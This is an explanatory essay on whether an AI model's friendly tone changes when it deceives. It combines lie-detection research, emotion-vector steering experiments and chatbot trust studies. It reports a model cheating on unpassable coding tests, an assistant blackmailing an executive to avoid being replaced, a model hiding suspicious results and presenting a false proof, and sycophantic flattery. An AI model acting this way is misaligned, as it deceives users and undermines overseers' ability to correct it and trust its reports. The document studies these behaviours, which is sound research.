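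Researchers now consider leakage a poor guide to lying, according to a 2025 survey of the field by Luke and colleagues, described in Markowitz and Levine's *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). They are more confident that honest accounts contain more details than lies do. Leakage theory also assumes that the liar feels an emotion and can't fully control their muscles or voice. Text shows neither muscles nor voice, so the findings about masked smiles give no direct reason to expect signs of deception in a cheerful written reply.

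### Speakers whom everyone believes

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people passively believe what others tell them unless something prompts them to doubt it. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest. It also leaves them open to the occasional lie, which they are most likely to uncover through evidence or a confession.

Levine uses "demeanor" for a cluster of behaviours that go together and create an overall impression, such as confidence, friendliness or authenticity. He and his colleagues identified 11 indicators that together make a speaker seem sincere. In a summary of this research, Levine reports that a speaker who seems sincere to one audience tends to seem sincere to others, even in other cultures. But for most people, an honest demeanor is not correlated with actual honesty.

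An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose judges believe a warm speaker 80% of the time and an awkward speaker 40% of the time, whether or not the speaker is lying. If both speakers lie in half of their statements, the judges are right about each speaker 50% of the time. If the warm speaker is always honest and the awkward one always lies, the judges are right 70% of the time overall and may think they are good at spotting lies. If the warm speaker always lies and the awkward one is always honest, the judges are right only 30% of the time.

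The judges have the same ability in all three cases. They cannot tell either speaker's lies from that speaker's truths, so d′ is zero for each speaker. Their threshold for calling a statement a lie differs, with c at about 0.84 for the warm speaker and −0.25 for the awkward one, so they miss four in five of the warm speaker's lies and two in five of the awkward speaker's.

A baby face, with large eyes and round cheeks, looks the same whether the speaker is lying or telling the truth, yet listeners trust baby-faced people more. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, having a baby face had a correlation of −.37 with suspicion across 14 groups of speakers. A friendly manner that never changes could likewise make people more likely to believe everything the speaker says.

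This shifts the main concern behind the concealment view from d′ to c. People were already poor at using emotional cues, so a speaker who removes them can lower d′ only slightly. A speaker who always seems friendly and confident could raise c by much more.

Levine also proposes that average accuracy is slightly above 50% because a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most liars are good enough to escape notice. The pooled figures fit a simple version of this idea. If judges always caught the transparent liars and called everyone else a liar 39% of the time, whether or not they were lying, about one liar in seven would have to be transparent for judges to catch 47% of lies and accept 61% of truths. If Levine is right, useful cues are rare but strong, as the contrast view requires.

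*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message*, a larger and more careful test, analysed more than 45,000 judgements of speakers who each contributed several messages. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, mostly because true messages were easier to classify than false ones. Speakers did not differ overall in how detectable they were, so catching someone in one lie does not mean their next lie will be easy to detect.

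The results still fit the idea of demeanor, because a speaker's truths could be easy to recognise and their lies hard, or the reverse. Someone who always looks honest would produce the first pattern. The judges differed in how often they said "lie" and in how confident they were, but hardly at all in accuracy.

The listener's mood can also affect trust. In *On Being Happy and Gullible*, Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East (2008) put participants in a happy, neutral or sad mood and showed them interviews with people accused of theft, who all denied it, some truthfully and some not. Sad participants were more sceptical and better at detecting the deceptive denials, while happy participants were more trusting.

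If friendly conversation puts people in a good mood, it could make them more gullible even when the friendliness is unrelated to whether the speaker is lying. But the sad judges may have done better partly because they needed less evidence to call someone a liar. The judges' moods were also created before the interviews, so the suspects' manner did not cause them. The experiment suggests that happy listeners are easier to deceive, but it does not show that a friendly deceiver makes a listener happy enough for this to matter.

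### When a change of manner looks like a lie

People do react to unusual behaviour, as the contrast view expects. In *Fishy-Looking Liars* (1992), Charles Bond and colleagues proposed that people infer deception from behaviour that violates their expectations. They tested this with odd actions, such as staring or raising an arm for no clear reason, and observers became suspicious of people who did these things, whether or not they were lying. Hartwig and Bond pooled this study with later ones and found a correlation of .29 between weird behaviour and suspicion. An earlier review they describe reached a similar conclusion about too much eye contact and unusually timed answers.

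These findings support only half of the contrast view, and they mostly concern behaviour that is odd for anyone rather than for one speaker. Unusual behaviour attracts attention, but observers found a raised arm suspicious even though it has no natural connection with lying. They would probably also suspect the speaker in the earlier example who turned cool for unrelated reasons.

Stress creates a similar problem between people. An innocent suspect may be afraid of not being believed, and fear looks much the same whatever causes it. Ekman called this the Othello error, after the Shakespeare character who mistakes his wife's fear for a sign of guilt.

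Bond and DePaulo compared speakers who had a special reason to seem honest with speakers who didn't. When judges could see the speakers but not hear them, they believed 47% of the messages from motivated speakers and 54% of those from unmotivated ones. These figures combine truth-tellers and liars, which suggests that wanting to be believed made speakers in general look less honest. When judges could only hear the speakers, motivation made no difference to how honest they seemed.

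The comparison is across studies, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. But its direction fits the Othello error, which affects some people more than others. Levine cites research in which observers judged autistic adults to be deceptive because of their manner. A listener who knew how an autistic person usually behaves could avoid that mistake with them.

This is the reasoning behind baselining, a technique in which interviewers first observe how a person normally behaves and then look for changes. There is good evidence that familiarity helps a little. In 21 experimental comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. If each group misjudged lies and truths at equal rates, d′ rose from about 0.11 to 0.30.

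That is the most direct support for the contrast view in the research on people. But while familiarity seems to make listeners better at spotting a lie, it also seems to make them less willing to suspect one. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges accepted 62% of messages from speakers they had encountered before and 55% from strangers. A long acquaintance with a friendly assistant could plausibly have both effects, though nobody can estimate the size of either from brief laboratory encounters.

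The choice of baseline also matters. Interview manuals often recommend using small talk, but people may behave differently when chatting about the weather than when answering an accusation, even if they are honest. In *Drop the Small Talk When Establishing Baseline Behaviour in Interviews* (2014), Sarah Ewens and colleagues found that both truth-tellers and liars behaved differently in the small talk than in the part of the interview that mattered. An interviewer who took any change as a sign of lying would therefore accuse many honest people.

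A better comparison uses statements the interviewer knows to be true, on a similar subject and with similar stakes. In an experiment by Nicola Palena and colleagues (2018), this kind of baseline was more useful than small talk for telling liars from truth-tellers. For example, an interviewer might first ask a suspect about the part of the day captured on video, then about the hour that wasn't. If the suspect's manner changes, the change of topic or the stress of the interview is less likely to be the reason.

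An AI assistant's cheerful replies about recipes and holiday plans are the equivalent of small talk. To judge the tone of a medical answer, the user would need earlier answers to similar questions and would need to know from another source that those answers were honest. Even interviewers, who can choose their questions to allow this comparison, gain only a modest advantage.

### Judging from text alone

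Most of this research involves faces and voices, while people usually read what an assistant writes. In the comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, accuracy from transcripts did not differ significantly from accuracy with sound alone or with sound and picture together, even though transcripts lack the cues that people most associate with emotion.

Removing the words had a much larger effect. People who watched silent video did 0.28 standard deviations worse than those who had the transcript, and 0.44 worse than those who had both sound and picture. Across all studies, judges of silent video were right 50.5% of the time. Any weak evidence of lying that people can use seems to come mainly from what speakers say and how they say it, rather than how they look.

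So reading a message instead of watching the speaker does not much reduce people's ability to detect lies, and it may make them warier. In five comparisons, judges rated messages 0.32 standard deviations less truthful when they read a transcript than when they saw and heard the speaker. A friendly assistant that communicates in text lacks the smiling face that makes people so ready to believe a speaker. But those transcripts recorded unpolished speech. An assistant's text is fluent and can include praise, sympathy and exclamation marks in every reply, so its readers may be less wary than readers of a transcript.

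Written lies can still differ from the truth in emotional tone. In *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (2015), Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined studies that used computers to count the words in true and false statements. Liars used slightly more negative emotion words and fewer words about what they had seen, heard or felt. A writer who stayed positive throughout would hide the difference in negative emotion, but human readers may hardly have been using it. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, negative statements correlated at .10 with actual lying and only .05 with suspicion.

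Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, write that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue that people can detect and use to identify lies. In recent work, Markowitz and Levine had four language models judge 700 statements from five collections, with and without access to writings on seven theories of deception. The models were right about 54.5% of the time either way, very close to the human average. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on how often the models judged statements true, which was 88% of the time with truth-default theory and only 32% with a theory about verifiable details.

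Given that pattern, telling users to distrust friendliness or watch for a change of tone could make them more suspicious without making them better at identifying false statements. Hartwig and Bond similarly report that training people to use real cues has produced little or no improvement. In one study, a course on cues unrelated to lying also helped slightly, perhaps because any training makes people try harder.

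Asking questions that liars and truth-tellers are likely to answer differently has worked better. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which all participants had touched a briefcase, and the liars had also stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers revealed at the start that they had found the person's fingerprints, liars could explain them as easily as truth-tellers, for instance by saying they had moved the briefcase while looking for something. Observers could not tell the two groups apart. When interviewers did not mention the fingerprints and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many liars denied having been near it.

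Levine likewise advises interviewers to ignore demeanor, learn the facts beforehand and check whether the answers fit them. A person using an AI assistant could ask about a drug trial they have already read, without first saying so. If the answer leaves out the trial's main side effect, the user has evidence that something is wrong, however pleasant the answer sounds. The omission could be an honest error, but the user would know to check the rest of the answer.

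## Does an AI's tone change when it deceives?

The contrast view holds only if deception disturbs an assistant's usual tone. Ekman and Friesen expected a human liar's hidden fear or guilt to cause such a disturbance. Language models may have no comparable feelings to hide, but researchers can now find patterns inside them that correspond to emotions, strengthen or weaken those patterns, and see how behaviour and wording change. Few of these experiments involve lying to a user, so much of the evidence is indirect.

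### Emotion vectors and steering

A language model represents each word or piece of a word it reads or writes as a long list of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

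The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without using the emotion's name or a synonym. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting direction for each emotion is called an emotion vector, and it is "active" when the model's activations point that way.

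The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said that Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than when they had taken 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical.

Steering shows whether a vector affects behaviour or is only correlated with it. Researchers add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it runs to strengthen the emotion concept, or subtract one to weaken it. A strength of 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

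Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, with no clear sign of a lasting mood. A model may therefore have no persistent guilt or fear that could affect its tone throughout a long conversation. The vectors' activity just before a reply begins also closely predicted the emotional content of its first 20 or so words, with a correlation of 0.87. In all eight test messages, the "loving" vector became more active at that point, even when the user was complaining about a useless answer. This may partly explain why an assistant sounds nice to everyone.

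In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, as in Claude, the main difference between the emotion vectors correlated with how pleasant people consider each emotion. The correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The researchers did not steer the models, so it is unclear whether the effects on behaviour are equally general.

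### Composed cheating and agitated cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers, with a time limit about five times too short for the longest list. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, and a simple formula gives the sum of such a list almost instantly. The model could either admit that it couldn't meet the limit or cheat by checking a few numbers, assuming the rest followed the same pattern, and applying the formula, which would give wrong sums for other lists.

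Across the seven tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered with the "desperate" vector at a strength of −0.1, and about 70% at +0.1. Cheating fell from about 65% when they suppressed the "calm" vector to about 10% when they strengthened it.

On the list task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Steering at a strength of 0.05, either towards "desperate" or away from "calm", raised this to 100%, but the two kinds of steering led to very different wording. In the example steered towards "desperate", the model worked through the problem in an ordinary technical tone and showed no clear sign of emotion as it wrote the cheat. In the example steered away from "calm", it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", wondered in capitals whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed.

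A reader watching for agitation would catch the second cheat but miss the first, in which the model sounded composed. The first example is a problem for the contrast view because the internal change that made the model cheat did not obviously change its tone. But it is only one transcript. To calculate a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to rate the tone of many cheating and honest transcripts, which this experiment did not do.

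The researchers also induced these states artificially, and they might affect the wording differently when they arise without steering. Desperation does seem to arise without steering, since in one unsteered transcript the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active after a cheat passed the tests. Cheating on a test is also different from lying to a user. The agitated model even noted that its code checked only the first 100 numbers of a long list. Presenting such code as a general solution could deceive someone, but the experiment measured how often the model cheated, not what it told anyone about the cheating.

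A second experiment, closer to an interaction between people, used a fictional company where an AI assistant called Alex learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72% when towards "desperate" and 66% when away from "calm".

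This time, the extra desperation showed in the text, but in private reasoning that the executive would never see. In a similar scenario without steering, the model's reasoning was urgent, but the blackmail email that followed was polite and businesslike. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, and the model then sounded more confident and expressed fewer moral doubts, which would have misled a reader who found confidence reassuring.

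Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether these vectors represent emotions. They may instead represent situations that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as running out of options. On this interpretation, steering towards "desperate" makes the model act as if it were running out of options, which is no reason to expect it to sound upset. The agitation that followed from suppressing "calm" would then be a change in style that happened to accompany the same cheating.

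To support this, Peiris cites an episode from Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model was asked to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the model's genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

The same report describes two episodes of concealment, which are closer to deception. In one, the model deliberately widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. According to Peiris, Anthropic analysed these episodes with other tools but did not report the emotion vector readings. Those readings could show whether concealment has a distinct emotional pattern inside the model, but not whether a reader could notice it in the model's tone.

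### Flattery can sound warmer

Sycophancy gives clearer evidence that tone and reliability can change together. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude with users who made very unlikely claims, for example that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was most active in the parts of a reply that indulged the user, and less active where the model gently disagreed. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, while steering away from them made replies less sycophantic but harsher.

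In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations, and proposed testing the belief by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it with a witness. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, the model said the user might have extraordinary intuition, called the ability a gift and ended with a yellow heart. When steered away from "loving" by the same amount, it raised much the same objections as it did without steering, but more bluntly.

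These results fit the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. They also show that tone is hard to use as a warning. The speaker in the earlier example became cooler when deceiving, but here the warmer answer is the less reliable one, and a cool reply may be a sign of candour. A user who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect wouldn't know which change to watch for. When the assistant is already friendly, extra warmth is also easier to miss than sudden coldness.

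Even a noticeable increase in warmth may be harmless. The "loving" vector was also strongly active when the model urged a user who was threatening suicide to call a crisis line. To test whether the assistant's warmth and judgement depend on whom it is trying to please, the user asking about the paintings could present the same ones as a stranger's.

### A more subdued assistant

Post-training, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant, seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the activity of the model's emotion vectors just before a reply, before and after post-training. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active, as were "spiteful" and "obstinate".

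The difference showed in some replies. When a user called the assistant practically perfect, the earlier version was flattered but modestly disagreed. The finished model said the praise was inaccurate and made it a bit uncomfortable. When another user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the assistant understood them, the finished model expressed its concern more directly than the earlier version.

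This casts some doubt on the idea of a uniformly cheerful assistant, but it does not show that the tone became less uniform. The changes post-training made to the vectors on neutral questions had a correlation of 0.90 with those it made on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training seems to have shifted the emotional profile in much the same direction whatever the subject, although the changes were somewhat larger for difficult questions. Its main effect may therefore have been on how cheerful the tone was rather than on how much it varied.

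A caring, subdued manner can be as steady as an exuberant one. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in the replies to the isolated user both before and after post-training. The experiment measured activity inside one company's model, and readers might not notice the same change in the text. Still, it gives a reason not to measure niceness by exclamation marks, since an assistant can lose most of them and still sound kind in every reply.

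### Does training for calm teach concealment?

An assistant that replies calmly to an insult might have no internal sign of anger, or it might represent anger without expressing it. To look for unexpressed emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. In one, an employee who desperately needs a promotion calmly praises the colleague who got it. They then calculated vectors for the emotion the character felt but didn't show, using every pairing of 15 emotions.

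The resulting "emotion deflection" vectors include one for anger, which is active when, for example, someone says "I am not angry" in circumstances where they probably would be. It points in a very different direction from the ordinary anger vector. When users insulted Claude and it answered calmly, the anger-deflection vector was active and the ordinary anger vector was not. While Claude was writing a calm, professional blackmail email, the deflection vector was active and the ordinary one was much less active.

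Deflection vectors seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion, and the researchers argue against reading them as anger hidden behind politeness. Steering towards one typically made fictional characters deny or play down the emotion, and had little effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone. The vectors were also active on some very positive messages, which the researchers could not explain. Staying polite to a rude user isn't deceptive, so an active deflection vector would not mean that the answer was false.

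Sofroniew and colleagues worry about a related risk, though they did not test it. They conjecture that if developers penalise displays of negative emotion, a model may keep the underlying representations and learn to conceal them. This concealment could then spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, much as training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave more widely. That would be worse than the loss of a cue that the concealment view describes, because the training would make deception itself more common.

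*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) investigated models that sounded distressed when users repeatedly rejected their answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most extreme. After eight attempts at an impossible number puzzle, it sometimes said it was breaking down and filled the page with sad faces. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and an average of 35% of Gemma's replies across the tests scored 5 or more.

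The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, each with a calm version to prefer and a frustrated one to avoid. The share of highly frustrated replies fell to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to subjects outside the training data. The calm replies were pleasant rather than neutral, and one began by telling the user that they were absolutely right to challenge the model again. The training therefore resembles what the conjecture describes, since it rewarded pleasant replies and discouraged displays of distress.

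Soligo and colleagues checked in two ways whether training had merely hidden the model's distress. First, they trained only some of the model's layers. They reasoned that if training had changed only how the model expressed its emotions, training the last layers should have been enough. It wasn't, but training a few layers near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them.

Second, they measured how strongly the model's middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words at each point in a conversation. In a conversation expressing frustration, the original model's score for anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first reply. When the retrained model processed the same conversation, its scores for negative emotions never rose above 0.2. The internal signs of negative emotion had fallen along with the displayed ones.

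This is evidence against the conjecture, but only for one model and one kind of training. A measure based on emotion words could miss a state that the model represents differently, and Soligo and colleagues note that nobody knows for certain which hidden emotions a detector should find. They also suspect that Gemma may be unable to manage its output strategically, and they worry more about concealment in more capable models. They did not test whether the training made Gemma more deceptive. Its score on TruthfulQA did not fall, but that test measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and a model that knows the truth can still mislead people.

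### How models talk when their role is to deceive

Games with secret roles give models an explicit reason to mislead. In Werewolf, a few "wolves" know one another's identities and try to pass as villagers, while the villagers try to find them and vote them out. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public speeches from 150 games played in Chinese by 12 language models.

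The main comparison used only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, because some villagers have special powers that give them particular things to talk about. The researchers counted words in 12 categories and adjusted for the length of each speech and the model that wrote it. Wolves used slightly more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty, and they hedged a little more. Deceptive agents in another game, RogueAI, also hedged and asked counter-questions.

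The differences are very small. After adjustment, wolves' speeches contain roughly one extra certainty match per 1,350 words, while a speech in these games has at most 240 Chinese characters. If one wolf speech and one villager speech are picked at random, the wolf's is only about four percentage points more likely to have the higher certainty score. A reader could not reliably identify a wolf from one confident speech. Since wolves scored higher on both certainty and uncertainty, it isn't clear whether readers should be suspicious of confidence or of doubt.

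Wolves also seemed to use more emotionally intense language, but this result depended almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai*, meaning "too". Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002. One wolf used the word to call two matching reports too much of a coincidence, which is an argument about evidence and doesn't necessarily express feeling. Wolves used fewer aggressive words than villagers, so a reader who expected the deceivers to sound hostile would have been slightly misled.

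Human ratings showed differences that the word counts did not. Three annotators rated 392 of the speeches from 0 to 3 without knowing the speakers' roles. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at disproportionate length, 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy and 0.19 higher for emotional emphasis. These differences are as much about how the wolves argued as how friendly they sounded, which suggests that overexplaining may be a better cue than emotional tone.

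Five language models acting as judges identified the speaker's role in 60.8% to 70.2% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If they misjudged wolves and villagers equally often, their d′ was between 0.55 and 1.06, above the 0.24 for people judging other people's lies. But the judges had seen two labelled speeches by the same model in each role, and users of an assistant rarely have that kind of baseline.

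Cui and colleagues did not check whether individual speeches were true, so some of the wolves' speeches may have been truthful and some of the villagers' wrong. The two groups also know different things and have different aims, which could affect how they speak. In a further experiment, six models wrote speeches for the same point in a game, first as villagers and then as wolves told to talk like villagers. The wolf speeches contained 0.164 more words of certainty per 100 words. Because the public conversation was the same, the instructions must have caused the difference, but they changed both the speaker's identity and its goal. Game characters also don't have to sound like friendly assistants, so these results do not show how much of the difference would remain in an assistant trained to be nice.

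*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared models with people in the similar game of Mafia. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of the games and guessed which two players were secretly in the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the games between GPT-4o agents and 59% of the games between people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models were better deceivers.

The evidence for that is weak. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so a random guess would be right 40% of the time, compared with 38% in the games between models. With only 35 games between models and 28 between people, a difference of six percentage points could easily be a coincidence. The judge could also read the players' votes and accusations, so the results show little about tone alone.

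### Innocent reasons for a change of tone

Even if deception sometimes changes an assistant's tone, many honest replies will also sound unusual. A refusal, for example, may sound stern because the request was harmful, and it can still be completely honest. In transcripts from Claude's training, Sofroniew and colleagues found the "angry" vector active when the model refused to help design features that would exploit children.

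Difficult tasks can have a similar effect. The "panicked" vector was active when a website was broken or a document contradicted itself. In one case the model wrote "Oh no!" when it found that a user account didn't exist, and it was telling the truth. In another, the model sounded increasingly frantic as it kept rechecking a word count, though it was apparently only trying to get the right answer.

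An assistant's baseline may also change during a long conversation, even if the user has come to know it well. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth as users kept rejecting its answers. In a long programming session, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used.

Instructions that the user doesn't see can also change a model's tone. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that a single line is enough to influence the emotional tone of the output. It also found that traces of the emotion in a user's message remain in a model's activations for hundreds of words or word pieces. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues,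 adding reassuring remarks to the prompts roughly halved Gemma's average frustration, from 4.3 to 2. By contrast, users who adjust ChatGPT's warmth setting know why its tone has changed.

Model updates can change an AI's tone for millions of people at once. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer.

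These users quickly noticed the change in tone, which fits the contrast view, but the cause was a new product. OpenAI had also tried to make GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so some of the coolness may have come from greater candour. Earlier that year, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Anyone who took that version as their baseline might have found a later honest reply suspiciously cold.

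A good cue for deception can become much less useful if it also has innocent causes. In the earlier example, the nearly constant speaker turned cool in 10% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, so a cool answer raised the probability of deception from 5% to 34.5%. Suppose that updates, long conversations and other innocent causes also made 5% of all answers cool, whether deceptive or honest. About 14.5% of deceptive answers and 6% of honest ones would then be cool. The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to about 2.4, and a cool answer would raise the probability of deception to only about 11%.

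A user can rule out some of these causes by asking the same question in a new conversation with the same settings. If the second reply sounds normal and gives the same answer, the length or mood of the first conversation probably explains the difference in tone. If the answer has changed, that is a stronger reason to check it than the tone alone.

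## Does a friendly manner lower people's guard or raise their suspicion?

If people respond to a constantly friendly assistant as they do to the sincere-seeming speakers in Levine's research, its manner will raise their threshold for suspicion (c). But people also distrust flatterers, so an assistant that praises everything might make them warier. Experiments with chatbots have found both reactions.

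### Warm answers to trivia questions

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help answer them. The researchers chose questions that chatbots often get wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but chatbots tend to name Asian elephants because a later study of elephants became more famous.

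Each participant saw three correct and three incorrect answers from the chatbot. Each answer appeared automatically, and participants could then question the chatbot, click a button to search Google or use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers generated neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and ended by cheerfully offering to explore the topic further. Right and wrong answers were equally warm, so the warmth was no evidence of whether an answer was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). The neutral chatbot's tone was just as constant, so the experiment compares two levels of warmth rather than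 a steady tone with a changing one. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.78, which is still above the scale's midpoint.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high if it was warm, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. In the fitted model, a typical participant has about a 35% chance of choosing the wrong answer with the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one. That difference is about as large as the one between two people whose general trust in chatbots is one standard deviation apart.

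Warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect when it was wrong. When the chatbot was right, warmth raised a typical participant's agreement from about 75% to 85%. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057), while the effect for wrong answers met it (p = .030), but the two effects are far too similar to show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong.

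Treating a rejected answer as one that the participant judged false gives rough values for d′ and c:

| Chatbot | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Warm | 47% | 15% | 0.98 | 0.57 |

By these figures, warmth barely affected people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them much more willing to accept both. This resembles the "more trusting" user in the first section, and is what one would expect if warmth neither added nor removed information.

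When the chatbot was wrong, warmth led more people to choose its answer but did not significantly reduce accuracy. Each question had four options, so some of the extra agreement probably replaced one mistake with another. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer, elephants, might have chosen another wrong animal instead of the correct answer, dolphins. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether two medicines are safe together, every additional person who accepted a wrong answer would lower accuracy.

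A warm manner also made no significant difference to whether people checked other sources. Eighty-two participants visited at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources. The estimates of warmth's effect are even less precise here than for agreement, so a moderate effect is still possible.

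People were also no more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones, even though many said they looked something up when an answer sounded wrong.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth. Three said it had made them more trusting, while four counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite its "very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people without their noticing. They may be right, but participants could also have noticed the friendly tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

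Their explanation is that warmth sways people who are unsure. A participant who finds one website favouring dolphins and another favouring elephants may side with the friendly chatbot. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how uncertain people were. The evidence that warmth had any effect is also fairly weak, since an analysis of all the answers together gave a positive but non-significant result (p = .077).

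Other studies have also mostly found that a personable manner increases trust. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports a Penn State study in which people trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the chatbots gave false information. But extroversion and a conversational style are not the same as warmth. Yazan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which people saw a warmer chatbot as less risky but were no more willing to accept it.

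### A polite chatbot that made people more careful

One experiment found that a polite manner helped people reject false answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had 120 students answer 30 difficult quiz questions with a simulated chatbot that gave 21 correct answers and 9 false ones. The chatbot added polite phrases such as "with respect" for 52 of the students and gave the other 68 a neutral version.

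Pak and colleagues report that students chose the chatbot's false answer at a rate of 0.25 with the neutral version and 0.20 with the polite one. The rates for its correct answers were 0.64 and 0.62. These figures fit the students' overall quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, rather than separate shares of the 9 false and 21 correct answers. On that reading, the results were as follows:

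| Chatbot | False answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83% | 91% | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Polite | 67% | 89% | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Students with the polite chatbot were therefore both warier and better at telling false answers from correct ones. Pak and colleagues reach the same conclusion but call the improvement in sensitivity modest. Their measure of sensitivity, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. Calculating this measure from the published rates without converting them gives almost the same values, so the improvement may look small because the rates were not converted.

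Students accepted two-thirds of the false answers even with the polite version. They saw after each question whether they had answered correctly, so they had repeated evidence that the chatbot made mistakes. Users of a real assistant are rarely corrected so quickly.

Politeness may have helped by making students pay more attention. Those with the polite chatbot rated the quiz more mentally demanding (4.7 versus 3.8) but did not trust the chatbot significantly less. Pak and colleagues also suggest that students may have examined the polite answers more closely because they expected a chatbot to sound neutral. If so, the benefit could fade as people get used to the style.

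The wording of the answers suggests another explanation. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. In the false answer, the architect was an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni, instead of Julia Morgan. The neutral version of this answer ended with the claim that Fabbroni's drawings had sold for millions, while the polite version ended with the claim that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry". A reader could easily take that phrase as a reason to doubt the story, and the polite version of the correct answer contained nothing like it.

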